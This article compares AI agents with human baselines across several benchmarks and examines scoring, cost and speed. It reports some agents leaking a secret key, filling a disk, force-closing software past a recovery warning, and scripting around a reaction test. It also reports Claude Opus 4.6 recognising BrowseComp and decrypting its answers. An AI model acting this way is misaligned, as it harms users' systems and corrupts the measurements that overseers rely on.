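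People can evidently do these tasks. Two annotators worked through each one from start to finish as a quality check, and the developers removed any that remained infeasible. But *OSWORLD 2.0* does not report how often people succeed under the rules that apply to agents, so the 79 points between Opus 4.8's success rate and 100% do not measure the gap between agents and people.

People would fail some of these tasks too. The students in the original study failed more than a quarter of tasks that typically took two minutes. Now suppose that a careful professional gets each checkpoint right 98% of the time, and that each mistake is independent of the others. The chance of passing all 27 is

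0.98²⁷ ≈ 0.58.

This person would finish 58% of the tasks, and the gap to Opus 4.8 would be about 37 points. Real mistakes tend to cluster, which would raise the 58%. The true figure could be well above or below 58%, and only a human trial with the same checkers could measure it.

The developers also compared success rates on shorter and longer tasks for four models, though not for Opus 4.8.

| Estimated human time | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
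|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the four models finished any of the 17 longest tasks. This shows that success was rare for them, but not that it was impossible. With so few tasks, an agent with a 5% chance of success on each would still finish none of them about 42% of the time.

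Task length only partly explains the agents' failures, since even the best of these models finished fewer than a quarter of the shortest tasks. The developers also averaged partial scores across five models on tasks that take people less than half an hour. The average was above 0.7 on only 11% of these tasks and below 0.3 on 44%.

### How agents fail at long jobs

Running out of steps doesn't explain GPT-5.5's failures. Its success rate was 13% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, according to the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 did improve with more steps, from 4.6% to 13.9%.

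GPT-5.5 stopped too soon on 90 of the 108 tasks, leaving something important undone or unchecked. It ran short of steps or time on only one. GPT-5.5 itself did the analysis behind these counts, and people then checked it. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

Many failures began with lost or outdated information. In one task, the agent fills in a purchase-order workbook while messages arrive in a team chat. One message makes an exception for one item, and a later one raises the hardware budget and changes the approved supplier. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.7 preserved the row but missed a late approval.

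Some agents carried on when they should have asked for help. In a visa application task, the user's financial certificate showed $12,000, but the programme cost $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the form without the evidence it needed. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the simulated user about it, received a corrected certificate and submitted the application.

Other tasks are hard because an agent sees the screen only as separate screenshots. On one hotel booking page, an advertisement keeps moving, so its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Most people would close the advertisement easily. Video causes similar trouble, because an agent that studies a few still frames can see what appears in a clip but not how fast one scene fades into the next.

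Agents that struggle to react in time can sometimes use code instead. GPT-5.5 passed a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game, which requires quick reactions, by adding a script to the page that read the screen and pressed the keys. The developers did not count this as evidence that the model itself could react in time.

Agents failed in a different way on specialist work. When an agent rebuilt the metal bracket from its engineering drawing, the result looked plausible but had the wrong geometry, and it received a partial score of 0.35.

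Agents also caused damage that the task scores may not reflect. One uploaded a project to a code-sharing site along with a secret access key. Another saw that the computer had about 398 MB of storage left and downloaded 372 MB of audio, and the disk then filled up. When a document recovery warning got in the way, one agent ignored it and repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close. Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface on 45 of the 108 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on 27.

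### Scores since the launch

Later scores on the new benchmark look much higher, partly because many of them include credit for unfinished tasks. Epoch AI charts the success rate, while Steel.dev, a site that tracks reported results, ranks systems by this partial score. The same run of Opus 4.8 can therefore appear as a 20.6% success rate or a 54.8% partial score.

The tasks also vary. An August 2026 release changed some of the tasks and the grading, and some companies report results only for an offline subset, the tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives partial scores on this subset but no success rates. A dash in the table means the source gives no success rate.

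| System | Success rate | Partial score | Tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 65.7% | August release, offline subset | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release | Steel.dev |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | August release, offline subset, best of three runs | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 70.2% | August release, offline subset | OpenAI |
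| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 70.5% | August release, offline subset | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | August release, offline subset | OpenAI |
| Simular's Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Release not stated | Steel.dev |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, with modified tasks and grading | Steel.dev |

This selection leaves out newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Most scores come from the companies that built the systems. The Claude Opus 5 result is an exception, since OpenAI says the benchmark's creators reproduced it.

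Sai's 73% is a partial score. Its success rate is about 28%, which is roughly eight points higher than Opus 4.8's, not three times as high, and even that comparison may involve different versions of the tasks. Ranking by partial score can also reverse the order of two agents. Sai leads Muse Spark 1.3 by six points on partial score, but Muse Spark finishes more tasks.

GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and Sai scored 73.0%. Both are partial scores, but Astra's covers only the offline subset. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest partial score in the table, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading.

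Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard gives each system a success rate and a partial score, which are 27.3% and 62.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It lists Claude Opus 5 twice at its maximum effort setting, with success rates of 31.43% and 44.33%, and does not explain the difference.

The higher figure cannot come from a single run over all 108 tasks, because 47 successes would give 43.5% and 48 would give 44.4%. It must be either an average of several runs or a score that excludes some tasks. Even the lower figure is about 11 points above the best result at launch.

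## How do agents and people compare on web research and tool use?

Whether agents or people score higher on web tasks, and by how much, depends on the benchmark. The best agents now match people on GAIA, a set of research questions, and still trail them by a few points on WebArena, which tests the use of websites. They outscore people on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find very obscure facts. The three benchmarks differ in how their tasks were chosen and which people were tested. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service, has no human score.

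### GAIA: simple questions, tedious to answer

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions with short factual answers. The questions were meant to be simple but perhaps tedious for people, and hard for the AI systems of the time. One of the easiest asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. One of the hardest starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The solver has to identify the one who looks smaller, find which astronaut group he joined, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space. Some questions come with a file, such as a spreadsheet or an audio recording.

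The researchers wrote the first questions themselves, and paid annotators from Surge AI wrote more. The annotators lived in the United States, and most had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. They were instructed to write questions that a person could answer in a reasonable amount of time. Two other annotators then independently answered each new question, and the human score of 92% comes from their answers. They scored 94% on the easiest of three levels, taking about 7 minutes per question, and 87% on the hardest, taking about 18 minutes.

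The 92% covers only questions that passed this check. A question passed if both annotators agreed with its writer, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. Of 623 new questions, 68% passed as written, and on the hardest level only 47% did. The researchers repaired or removed the rest. Most of these were probably ambiguous, but the rule also excludes any clear question so hard that both annotators got it wrong.

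The effect of that exclusion is small if mistakes are random. Suppose each annotator has the same chance *s* of answering any clear question correctly. Among the questions that at least one of the two gets right, the average score is

*s* / (1 − (1 − *s*)²) = 1 / (2 − *s*).

A score of 92% then implies that *s* is about 91%, so the rule added less than a point. If mistakes cluster on the hardest questions, the rule added more.

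In 2023 the best AI score was 15%, 77 points below the human score. GPT-4 achieved it using plugins that the researchers picked by hand for each question. It answered 30% of the easiest questions and none of the hardest.

That gap has closed, and the best agents are now roughly level with people rather than ahead of them. The official GAIA leaderboard lists a system from CustomGPT.ai at 93.36% in June 2026, and Steel.dev lists another at 92.36% in April. The leaderboard uses about 300 questions with secret answers, so the higher score is only about four questions above the human average. It also records each team's best run, whereas the human score averages every attempt.

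These systems are specialised, and models run in general-purpose harnesses have scored lower. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), researchers at Princeton ran many models in two shared harnesses on 165 GAIA questions whose answers are public. Claude Opus 4 had the best result, 64.8%. One run in a later Princeton set, *Robustness on GAIA*, scored 74.7%, which is 17 points below the human score.

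The harness affected some models' GAIA scores more than others. GPT-4.1 scored about 50% in both harnesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% in one and 37.0% in the other, although the higher-scoring run also used a higher effort setting. The evidence for parity with people on GAIA therefore comes from a few carefully built systems and doesn't show that strong models in general would reach the human score of 92% in an ordinary harness.

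### WebArena: jobs on copies of websites

WebArena's 812 tasks take place on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and software for managing a shop. Some tasks require finding information, such as when the user last bought shampoo, while others require changing something on a site. In one, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums, plan an efficient route between them and add it to a project's description page.

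The developers produced these tasks from 241 templates. The computer science students who supplied the human score attempted one task from each of 170 templates, averaging just under two minutes per task. They completed 133 (78.24%). They did somewhat better on navigating or changing a site (81%) than on finding information (75%). They also recognised every impossible task in their sample, but the published percentages imply that there were only seven.

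According to the WebArena project's results sheet, the human score covers "Selected tasks by templates". Agents normally attempt all 812 tasks, so a template with many variants counts for more in their scores than in the human score. Variants can also differ in difficulty. In one template, the agent must copy code projects to the user's account, and the variants range from a single project to every project that Facebook has published.

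The students' recorded mistakes don't support treating their score as a limit on what anyone could achieve, as some later researchers have done. *WebATLAS* (2025), for example, cites the 78% as the reason that many WebArena tasks "cannot be performed". Half of the mistakes were slips, such as misreading the task or forgetting part of the answer. The rest were more serious, but they don't show that the tasks were impossible either.

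The human score is not typical of the public because the computer science students who were tested had an advantage on several tasks. Those tasks depend on knowing what a merge request is (a proposal to add changes to a shared code project), and the benchmark's developers acknowledge that an average user may not know this.

GPT-4's best score in 2023 was 14.41%, achieved without the hint in the students' guidelines that some tasks might be impossible. When GPT-4 received the same hint, it declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible and its score fell to 11.70%. As of October 2026, the highest score Steel.dev had recorded on the original benchmark was 74.3%, from a system built on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 and dated February 2026. The gap between agents and the students has shrunk from 64 points to about 4.

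OpenAI reported a score of 67.3% for GPT-5.4 on WebArena Verified, a revised version of WebArena. *WebArena Verified* keeps the same websites but, after an audit of all 812 tasks, clarifies ambiguous instructions and repairs faulty checkers. The original checker could accept any answer that contained the expected text, even if the agent had added something wrong. The new one compares answers more strictly and checks the site's underlying data when a task should have changed it.

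As with OSWorld, the human score comes from the version before the revision. The students scored 78.24%, 11 points above GPT-5.4's 67.3%, but clearer instructions might have prevented many of their mistakes. If the revision had prevented every failure caused by misreading or incomplete work, they would have scored about 89%, 22 points above GPT-5.4. Stricter checkers, however, could have lowered their score. GPT-5.4 and the DeepSeek system were scored on different tests, so GPT-5.4's lower score doesn't show that it is worse.

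### BrowseComp: facts that are hard to find

The questions in OpenAI's BrowseComp have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, human trainers wrote the questions on topics they knew, combining enough clues to make a second correct answer unlikely. They checked that models such as GPT-4o could not solve the questions easily, and revised or rejected any that could be answered quickly.

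Trainers then attempted 1,255 of the questions and solved 29.2% within two hours. Weights & Biases does not report how many of the trainers' answers matched the reference answers, so the share they got right may be lower. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a later benchmark with the same two-hour limit, counts a question as solved only if two experts judge the answer correct.

The human score of 29% on BrowseComp follows from the way the trainers chose the questions. On most benchmarks, a score that low would suggest unsuitable baseliners or broken tasks. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) used ten BrowseComp questions to screen its own annotators, who needed to answer at least two correctly to pass and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

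*LiveBrowseComp* also gives agent scores on the original BrowseComp. With search tools and four tries per question, MiniMax M2.5 found the right answer at least once on 73% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on about 70%. The trainers' figure doesn't allow for four tries, so the fair comparison is with a single try by the agent. If every question were equally hard for MiniMax M2.5, its chance of success on one try would be about 28%, because

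1 − (1 − 0.28)⁴ ≈ 0.73.

Real questions vary in difficulty, so the single-try score is higher than it would be if every question were equally hard. It can be at most 73%, the score of a model that always solved 73% of the questions and never solved the others. This agent is therefore at worst roughly level with the trainers, and it is probably well ahead. MiniMax has since released a newer model, M3.

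Part of an agent's advantage is persistence, because it doesn't get bored. When an answer is easy to check, a searcher can keep testing candidates until one fits all the clues. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of being right. A person who checks one every two minutes gets through 60 in two hours and has a 45% chance of finding the answer. An agent that checks 300 has a 95% chance, even if it is no better at choosing candidates.

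Agents also know more before they start. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions within four tries without any tools. *LiveBrowseComp* then had models search a fixed library with all documents supporting the right answers removed, and MiniMax M2.5's score fell to 8.0%. In ordinary searches, more than half of the models' queries came from their own reasoning rather than from something they had found. Even when a search returned evidence for the answer, the models used it less than a third of the time.

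The researchers concluded that agents often guess an answer from memory and use the web to confirm it. This is a good way to answer a question, and people do it too, but it means that a BrowseComp score measures both knowledge and search skill. The score may not predict how well an agent will answer questions about very recent events.

*LiveBrowseComp*'s 335 questions depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before the developers built it. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed a similar amount of effort on both. This suggests much of the agents' lead on BrowseComp comes from what they already know.

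Leaked answers could inflate the lead as well. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp answers have appeared in academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where an agent can find them while searching. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Neither way of getting answers demonstrates research ability, and in practice the trainers couldn't use them.

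### τ-bench: no human in the agent's seat

*τ-bench* ("tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how well an agent serves customers of an online shop or an airline, with a language model playing the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop's rules allow only the return or the exchanges, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if it has told her both figures and the shop's database shows the return of the bottle and no other change.

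Yao and colleagues report no test in which a person did the agent's job. To find faulty tasks, they ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each of the 115 shop tasks and examined those where it rarely or never succeeded. This helped them remove ambiguities from the customers' instructions, but it doesn't measure how often a trained service worker would pass. They acknowledge that checking the tasks this way may have biased them in favour of that model.

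In later τ-bench studies, people play the customers, so a "human" result may be the score of an AI agent serving them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers with real people on 165 tasks and kept the agent and scoring the same, which tests whether the simulated customers are realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for real ones.

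In 2024 GPT-4o, the best model tested, passed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Scores have since risen a great deal. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) collected 9,876 public runs on τ²-bench, a newer version that adds technical support for mobile phones. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, succeeded in 82.5% of these runs overall, with rates of 78% for both the airline and the shop and 89% for phone support.

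Without a human run, the size of the gap is unknown. People cannot score above 100%, so they could lead these runs by at most 17.5 points, and they might well trail them. It would be wrong to use 100% as the human score because, according to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, τ-bench still contains tasks that nobody can solve and others without a single fixed outcome.

The missing baseline also makes it hard to judge the agents' reliability. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* tries at the same task, averaged over tasks. GPT-4o's average chance of succeeding on all eight tries at a shop task was below 25%, which seems low for a customer service agent. Nobody has measured how often a person would handle the same customer correctly all eight times.

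The tasks are short enough that a baseline from experienced service staff should cost far less than the multi-day baselines METR would need.

### How task selection changes the sign

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate questions. People solve 90% of one half and 10% of the other, and an agent solves 50% of each half. Neither side is better overall, but the developer can produce any of these results by choosing which questions to publish:

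| Questions published | People | Agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| The 500 that people find easy | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| The 500 that people find hard | 10% | 50% | −40 points |

GAIA's instructions favoured questions that people find easy, while BrowseComp's favoured questions that people find hard. An agent can therefore be well ahead of people on BrowseComp but only level with them on GAIA. Agents may be far behind on other tasks. *LiveAgentBench* (2026), which uses practical tasks with fixed answers, reported scores of 69.25% for people and 23.85% for agents.

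Developers also tend to choose tasks that current models fail, which makes the first published gap larger than it would be on unselected tasks. This effect fades because newer models may be able to answer the questions GPT-4o failed. The effect of choosing tasks that are hard for people lasts longer. People are no better at finding obscure facts than they were when the trainers wrote BrowseComp, so the human score stays low while agents' scores rise.

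The choice of tasks can change how agents rank. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let members of the public set their own computer tasks and judge two anonymous agents side by side. The researchers then split 1,000 of these tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first on both sets, but the order below it changed. UI-TARS-1.5, for example, ranked higher on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's. Developers can tune an agent to a familiar benchmark, whereas people taking the test usually see the tasks for the first time.

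When the gap is small, the choice of human baseliners can determine whether people or agents score higher. On the original WebArena, the students lead the best recorded agent by about four points. If ordinary web users scored five points lower than the students, they would be behind the agent. Experienced shop managers and software developers, tested on the sites they use at work, might be far ahead.

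BrowseComp's human baseline has a similar weakness. Question writers chose subjects they knew well, but the people who tried to answer the questions couldn't choose their subjects. A film historian might quickly find an obscure director who would take a non-specialist all afternoon to find. The low human score shows only that these facts are hard for a capable non-specialist to find in two hours.

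## What changes when actions, speed and cost are counted?

A success rate doesn't measure how many actions an agent took, how long it needed or what it cost. The best agents now use about half as many actions as a typical successful player on unfamiliar puzzle games, but they cost several times as much per game. The fastest high-scoring agents finish short desktop tasks in about a minute and a half, which is probably quicker than the students whose results make up OSWorld's human score.

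### Learning a game from scratch

The main test of action efficiency is *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of 135 puzzle games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. General knowledge helps little because the games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols (green never means "go").

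Only moves in the game count as actions. Nothing happens on the screen while a player thinks, so an agent could reason for an hour before each move without lowering its score.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public (486 according to the benchmark's technical report), who played in person at a testing centre in San Francisco. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, enough for about nine games. Each person had one attempt at each game and could restart the current level but not return to a finished one. Staff prompted players to stop after 20 minutes and cut them off after 30. Players received between $115 and $140, plus $5 for every game they finished.

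The bonus rewarded people for finishing games, but it also gave them a reason to abandon a hard game and look for an easier one, much like METR's payment scheme. The developers excluded sessions from players who rushed through games this way, along with any play of 30 actions or fewer. Both exclusions probably make people look more successful, because they remove players who gave up early. Even so, half of the remaining failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, so running out of time doesn't explain most of the failures.

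### What "100%" means here

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people finished each one. In the data for the 25 public games, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. One game accounts for 54 of the 342 plays, but excluding it raises the figure only to 45%.

Completion rates varied widely across the 25 games. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. In 15 of the games, most players didn't finish, though many of them got far. On bp35, for example, four others completed eight of the nine levels.

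On ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, "100%" also meant that at least two people had solved each task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports no known case of anyone scoring 100% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private test.

### How the score works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives each completed level a score of

(human baseline actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

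An unfinished level scores zero. The human baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. When the number of these players is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. The game score is an average of the level scores weighted by level number, so level three counts three times as much as level one. A player who doesn't finish every level cannot score 100%, however efficiently they completed the others.

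Here is an example with three levels.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |

The game score is

(1 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25) / 6 = 50.5%.

This agent finished every level, so its success rate is 100%. It took 95 actions, while the human baselines total 60. Dividing 60 by 95 would give a score of 63%, but squaring and weighting lower it to 50.5%.

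The technical report gives reasons for both choices. Without squaring, an agent that needed twice as many actions as people would get half marks, which the developers thought too generous to an agent that tries everything. The weights reduce the influence of the first level, which random moves sometimes solve. Scoring each level separately also stops long levels from dominating the score. In one game, the sixth level takes people about 50 actions and the first takes fewer than five.

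The rule was stricter when the benchmark launched in March 2026. The baseline was then the second-best of about ten players, and an agent could score no more than 1 on any level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* noted that "machines and humans aren't measured on the same scale". An agent that played exactly like a typical successful person would have scored well below 100%.

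Suppose the second-best player in the example needed only 15 actions on level three. Under the old rule, the agent's score for that level would be (15 / 60)², or about 0.06, and its game score would be 41.1% instead of 50.5%.

In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player as the baseline and raised the cap to 1.15, partly because the old baseline could depend on luck. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option was better, and the wrong one ruled out the shortest route. A player who guessed right could set a baseline that others had little chance of matching. Under the old cap, someone could also beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score less than 100%.

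It says the changes added only about half a percentage point to human and AI scores. One reason may be that the old and new baselines are often the same. If only two or three people complete a level, the second-best player is also the median player under ARC Prize's rule. This happens on the final level, which has the most weight, in five of the 25 public games.

In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum post about the revised rule, momom2 objects that squaring penalizes below-human performance for no good reason and that the baseline is noisy. The complaint about noise seems fair, since a few players can set the baseline for a late level.

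momom2 roughly estimates that an ordinary person would score 40% to 80% on average. The public data allow a partial check, because exactly ten people played five of the games and ARC Prize lists how many levels each of them completed. The table shows the highest average score those ten people could have received, which assumes they were perfectly efficient on every level they completed.

| Game | Players who finished | Highest possible average score |
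|---|---|---|
| ar25 | 5 of 10 | 74% |
| ft09 | 4 of 10 | 46% |
| ka59 | 3 of 10 | 44% |
| r11l | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| vc33 | 6 of 10 | 71% |

The average across the five games is 67%. The players' real average must be lower, since many took more actions than the baseline. Players also finished these five games more often than the public games as a whole. Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans "reliably score >90%" on the benchmark, but the average player cannot have scored that high on these games.

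### From under 1% to 99.9%

ARC Prize bases its official scores for AI models on 55 semi-private games, which it doesn't publish but does use to test models over the internet. It excludes the public games because people can prepare for them. To demonstrate this, it released a program that completes all 25 public games by replaying human moves.

At launch, every frontier model tested scored below 1%. Alberto reports that Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in a different harness.

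The testing rules may have lowered some of the earlier scores. ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, to save money. The developers call the effect on scores negligible, since an agent that finished at that point would earn only 4% for the level. But players have to complete the levels in order, so an agent stopped on level two also loses the chance to do well on level three.

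### What the harness changes

The two harnesses differ in what information the model keeps between moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. When the conversation gets too long, the Provider Adapter condenses earlier material, a process called compaction.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives Astra's score and total cost at six levels of reasoning effort. Dividing each total by the 55 games gives the cost per game.

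| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $905 per game | 96.7%, $426 per game |
| Low | 17.5%, $694 | 98.0%, $387 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $874 | 98.4%, $351 |
| High | 54.8%, $740 | 99.9%, $342 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $678 | 98.4%, $330 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $475 | 98.6%, $315 |

The harness affected Astra's performance much more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

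The Provider Adapter score is more comparable to human scores than the standard harness score is, at least as far as memory is concerned. The human players had no notepad, but they could remember why they had made their last move. In the standard harness, a model loses its reasons for a move unless it writes them down.

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

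OpenAI had already criticized the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and enabling compaction tripled GPT-5.6's scores. With those settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of the game cd82, while no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Eight of 11 people had finished that game.

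GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with these settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI compared this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 had run in the official harness, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but he considers this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

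ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that modelled the movements of guards. ARC Prize warns against comparing these results directly with those of the human players, who had no such tools.

### Fewer actions than people

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected that an AI able to finish a game might still need far more exploration than a person.

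The benchmark score barely reflects the size of this lead because it is capped at 1.15. An agent reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so using 50% fewer doesn't raise the score further.

Part of the explanation may be that agents describe the rules more precisely. Astra's notes included coordinates, the state of each mechanism and the exact order of planned moves. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games. In half of the 144 successful human plays, the player described some rule only loosely, for example saying that an enemy follows the player without saying how far behind. Agents did this in only 14% of 119 successful runs. People also explored more often without a particular idea to test, which can use up actions.

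This evidence is suggestive at best. The agents in that comparison used other harnesses, and the researchers had told people to prioritize detailed commentary over speed. A player may also know a rule precisely but describe it loosely. People and agents later corrected similar shares of their recorded false conclusions about the rules. People corrected 11 of 15 (73%), and agents corrected 451 of 593 (76%).

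ARC Prize concludes that Astra has surpassed people on its measure of action efficiency, but not that Astra is an AGI. The games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a game.

Even Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness may be as good as a typical person's score. Players can average at most 67% on the five public games in the table above, and the private games are significantly harder for people, according to the technical report. ARC Prize has not published completion rates for the private games, so outsiders cannot make the comparison directly.

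### What a game costs

ARC Prize divides the $115 session fee by nine games and gets $12.78 per attempt, before bonuses. Astra's cheapest run cost $315 per game, about 25 times as much.

But people failed more than half of their attempts on the public games, while Astra rarely failed. The cost per finished game is therefore a better comparison. With the 42% completion rate from the public games and the $5 bonus, a finished game costs

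$12.78 / 0.42 + $5 ≈ $35.

At the top fee of $140, it costs about $42. Astra was roughly seven to nine times as expensive as the people. The true ratio is probably smaller, because people would finish fewer of the harder private games, which would raise their cost per finished game.

ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a player's brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. Comparing that figure with Astra's bill is of little use, because the price of running a model includes much more than electricity.

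In the Provider Adapter, Astra's cost per game fell steadily as reasoning increased, from $426 with no reasoning to $315 at maximum effort. Extra reasoning costs money at each move, but it can save money overall if it prevents enough wasted moves.

### Speed on real software

An agent can use few actions and still be slow. In 2025, agents were much slower than people on ordinary desktop tasks. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, timed Agent S2 on 37 OSWorld tasks. The agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they thought a typical user could do in under 30 seconds. They did not time people on this task, but even if a person needed two minutes, the agent would have taken six times as long.

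Calls to large models for planning each step and reviewing the previous one took up 75% to 94% of the time. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because each call included the history of all earlier steps.

To count wasted steps, two graduate students worked out the shortest route they could find through each of the 369 OSWorld tasks. They then checked each other's routes and performed them on the benchmark's virtual computer. Abhyankar and colleagues gave each successful agent run a score equal to

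steps in the shortest route / steps the agent took,

and gave failed runs zero. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 had a success rate of 41.4%, but its average on this measure was 28.2%. On the tasks it finished, then, the shortest route was on average 28.2 / 41.4, or 68%, as long as the agent's. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

These routes are a stricter standard than a human baseline because the students could study a task before writing down its route, whereas a first-time user would open some wrong menus. The results show that agents wasted steps, but don't show whether they wasted more than people would.

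Agents have since become much faster. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on identical virtual machines, from when they received an instruction until they stopped. It used 50 representative OSWorld tasks and 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, and its scores include partial credit.

On OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 90.8% and took an average of 90 seconds per task. The students in the original OSWorld study took a median of 112 seconds. Their average was probably much higher, since a good number of tasks took them 15 minutes or more. Astra was therefore probably faster than the students, but it worked on a selection of revised tasks, and the students were new to the software. Nobody has shown that Astra is faster than someone who uses these programs every day.

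On OSWorld 2.0, Astra at high effort scored 75.0% and averaged 914 seconds, or about 15 minutes, per run. The benchmark's developers estimate that a person needs a median of 1.6 hours to finish a task, so the agent seems to be about six times faster. But the agent's average includes runs in which it left work undone, and giving up early lowers that average.

### What makes an agent faster

Less reasoning doesn't always save time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 492 seconds per OSWorld task at low reasoning effort and 268 seconds at medium effort, where it also scored higher (57.6%, compared with 33.6% at low effort). At low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

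More reasoning does not always improve a model's score. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on OSWorld at both low and medium reasoning effort, but medium effort took about twice as long and cost about twice as much. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, going from low to medium effort raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9%.

Agents save time by sending several actions in one reply, such as clicking a field, typing a name and pressing Enter. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited Astra at its extra-high setting to one action per reply, its score stayed at 91.6% but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

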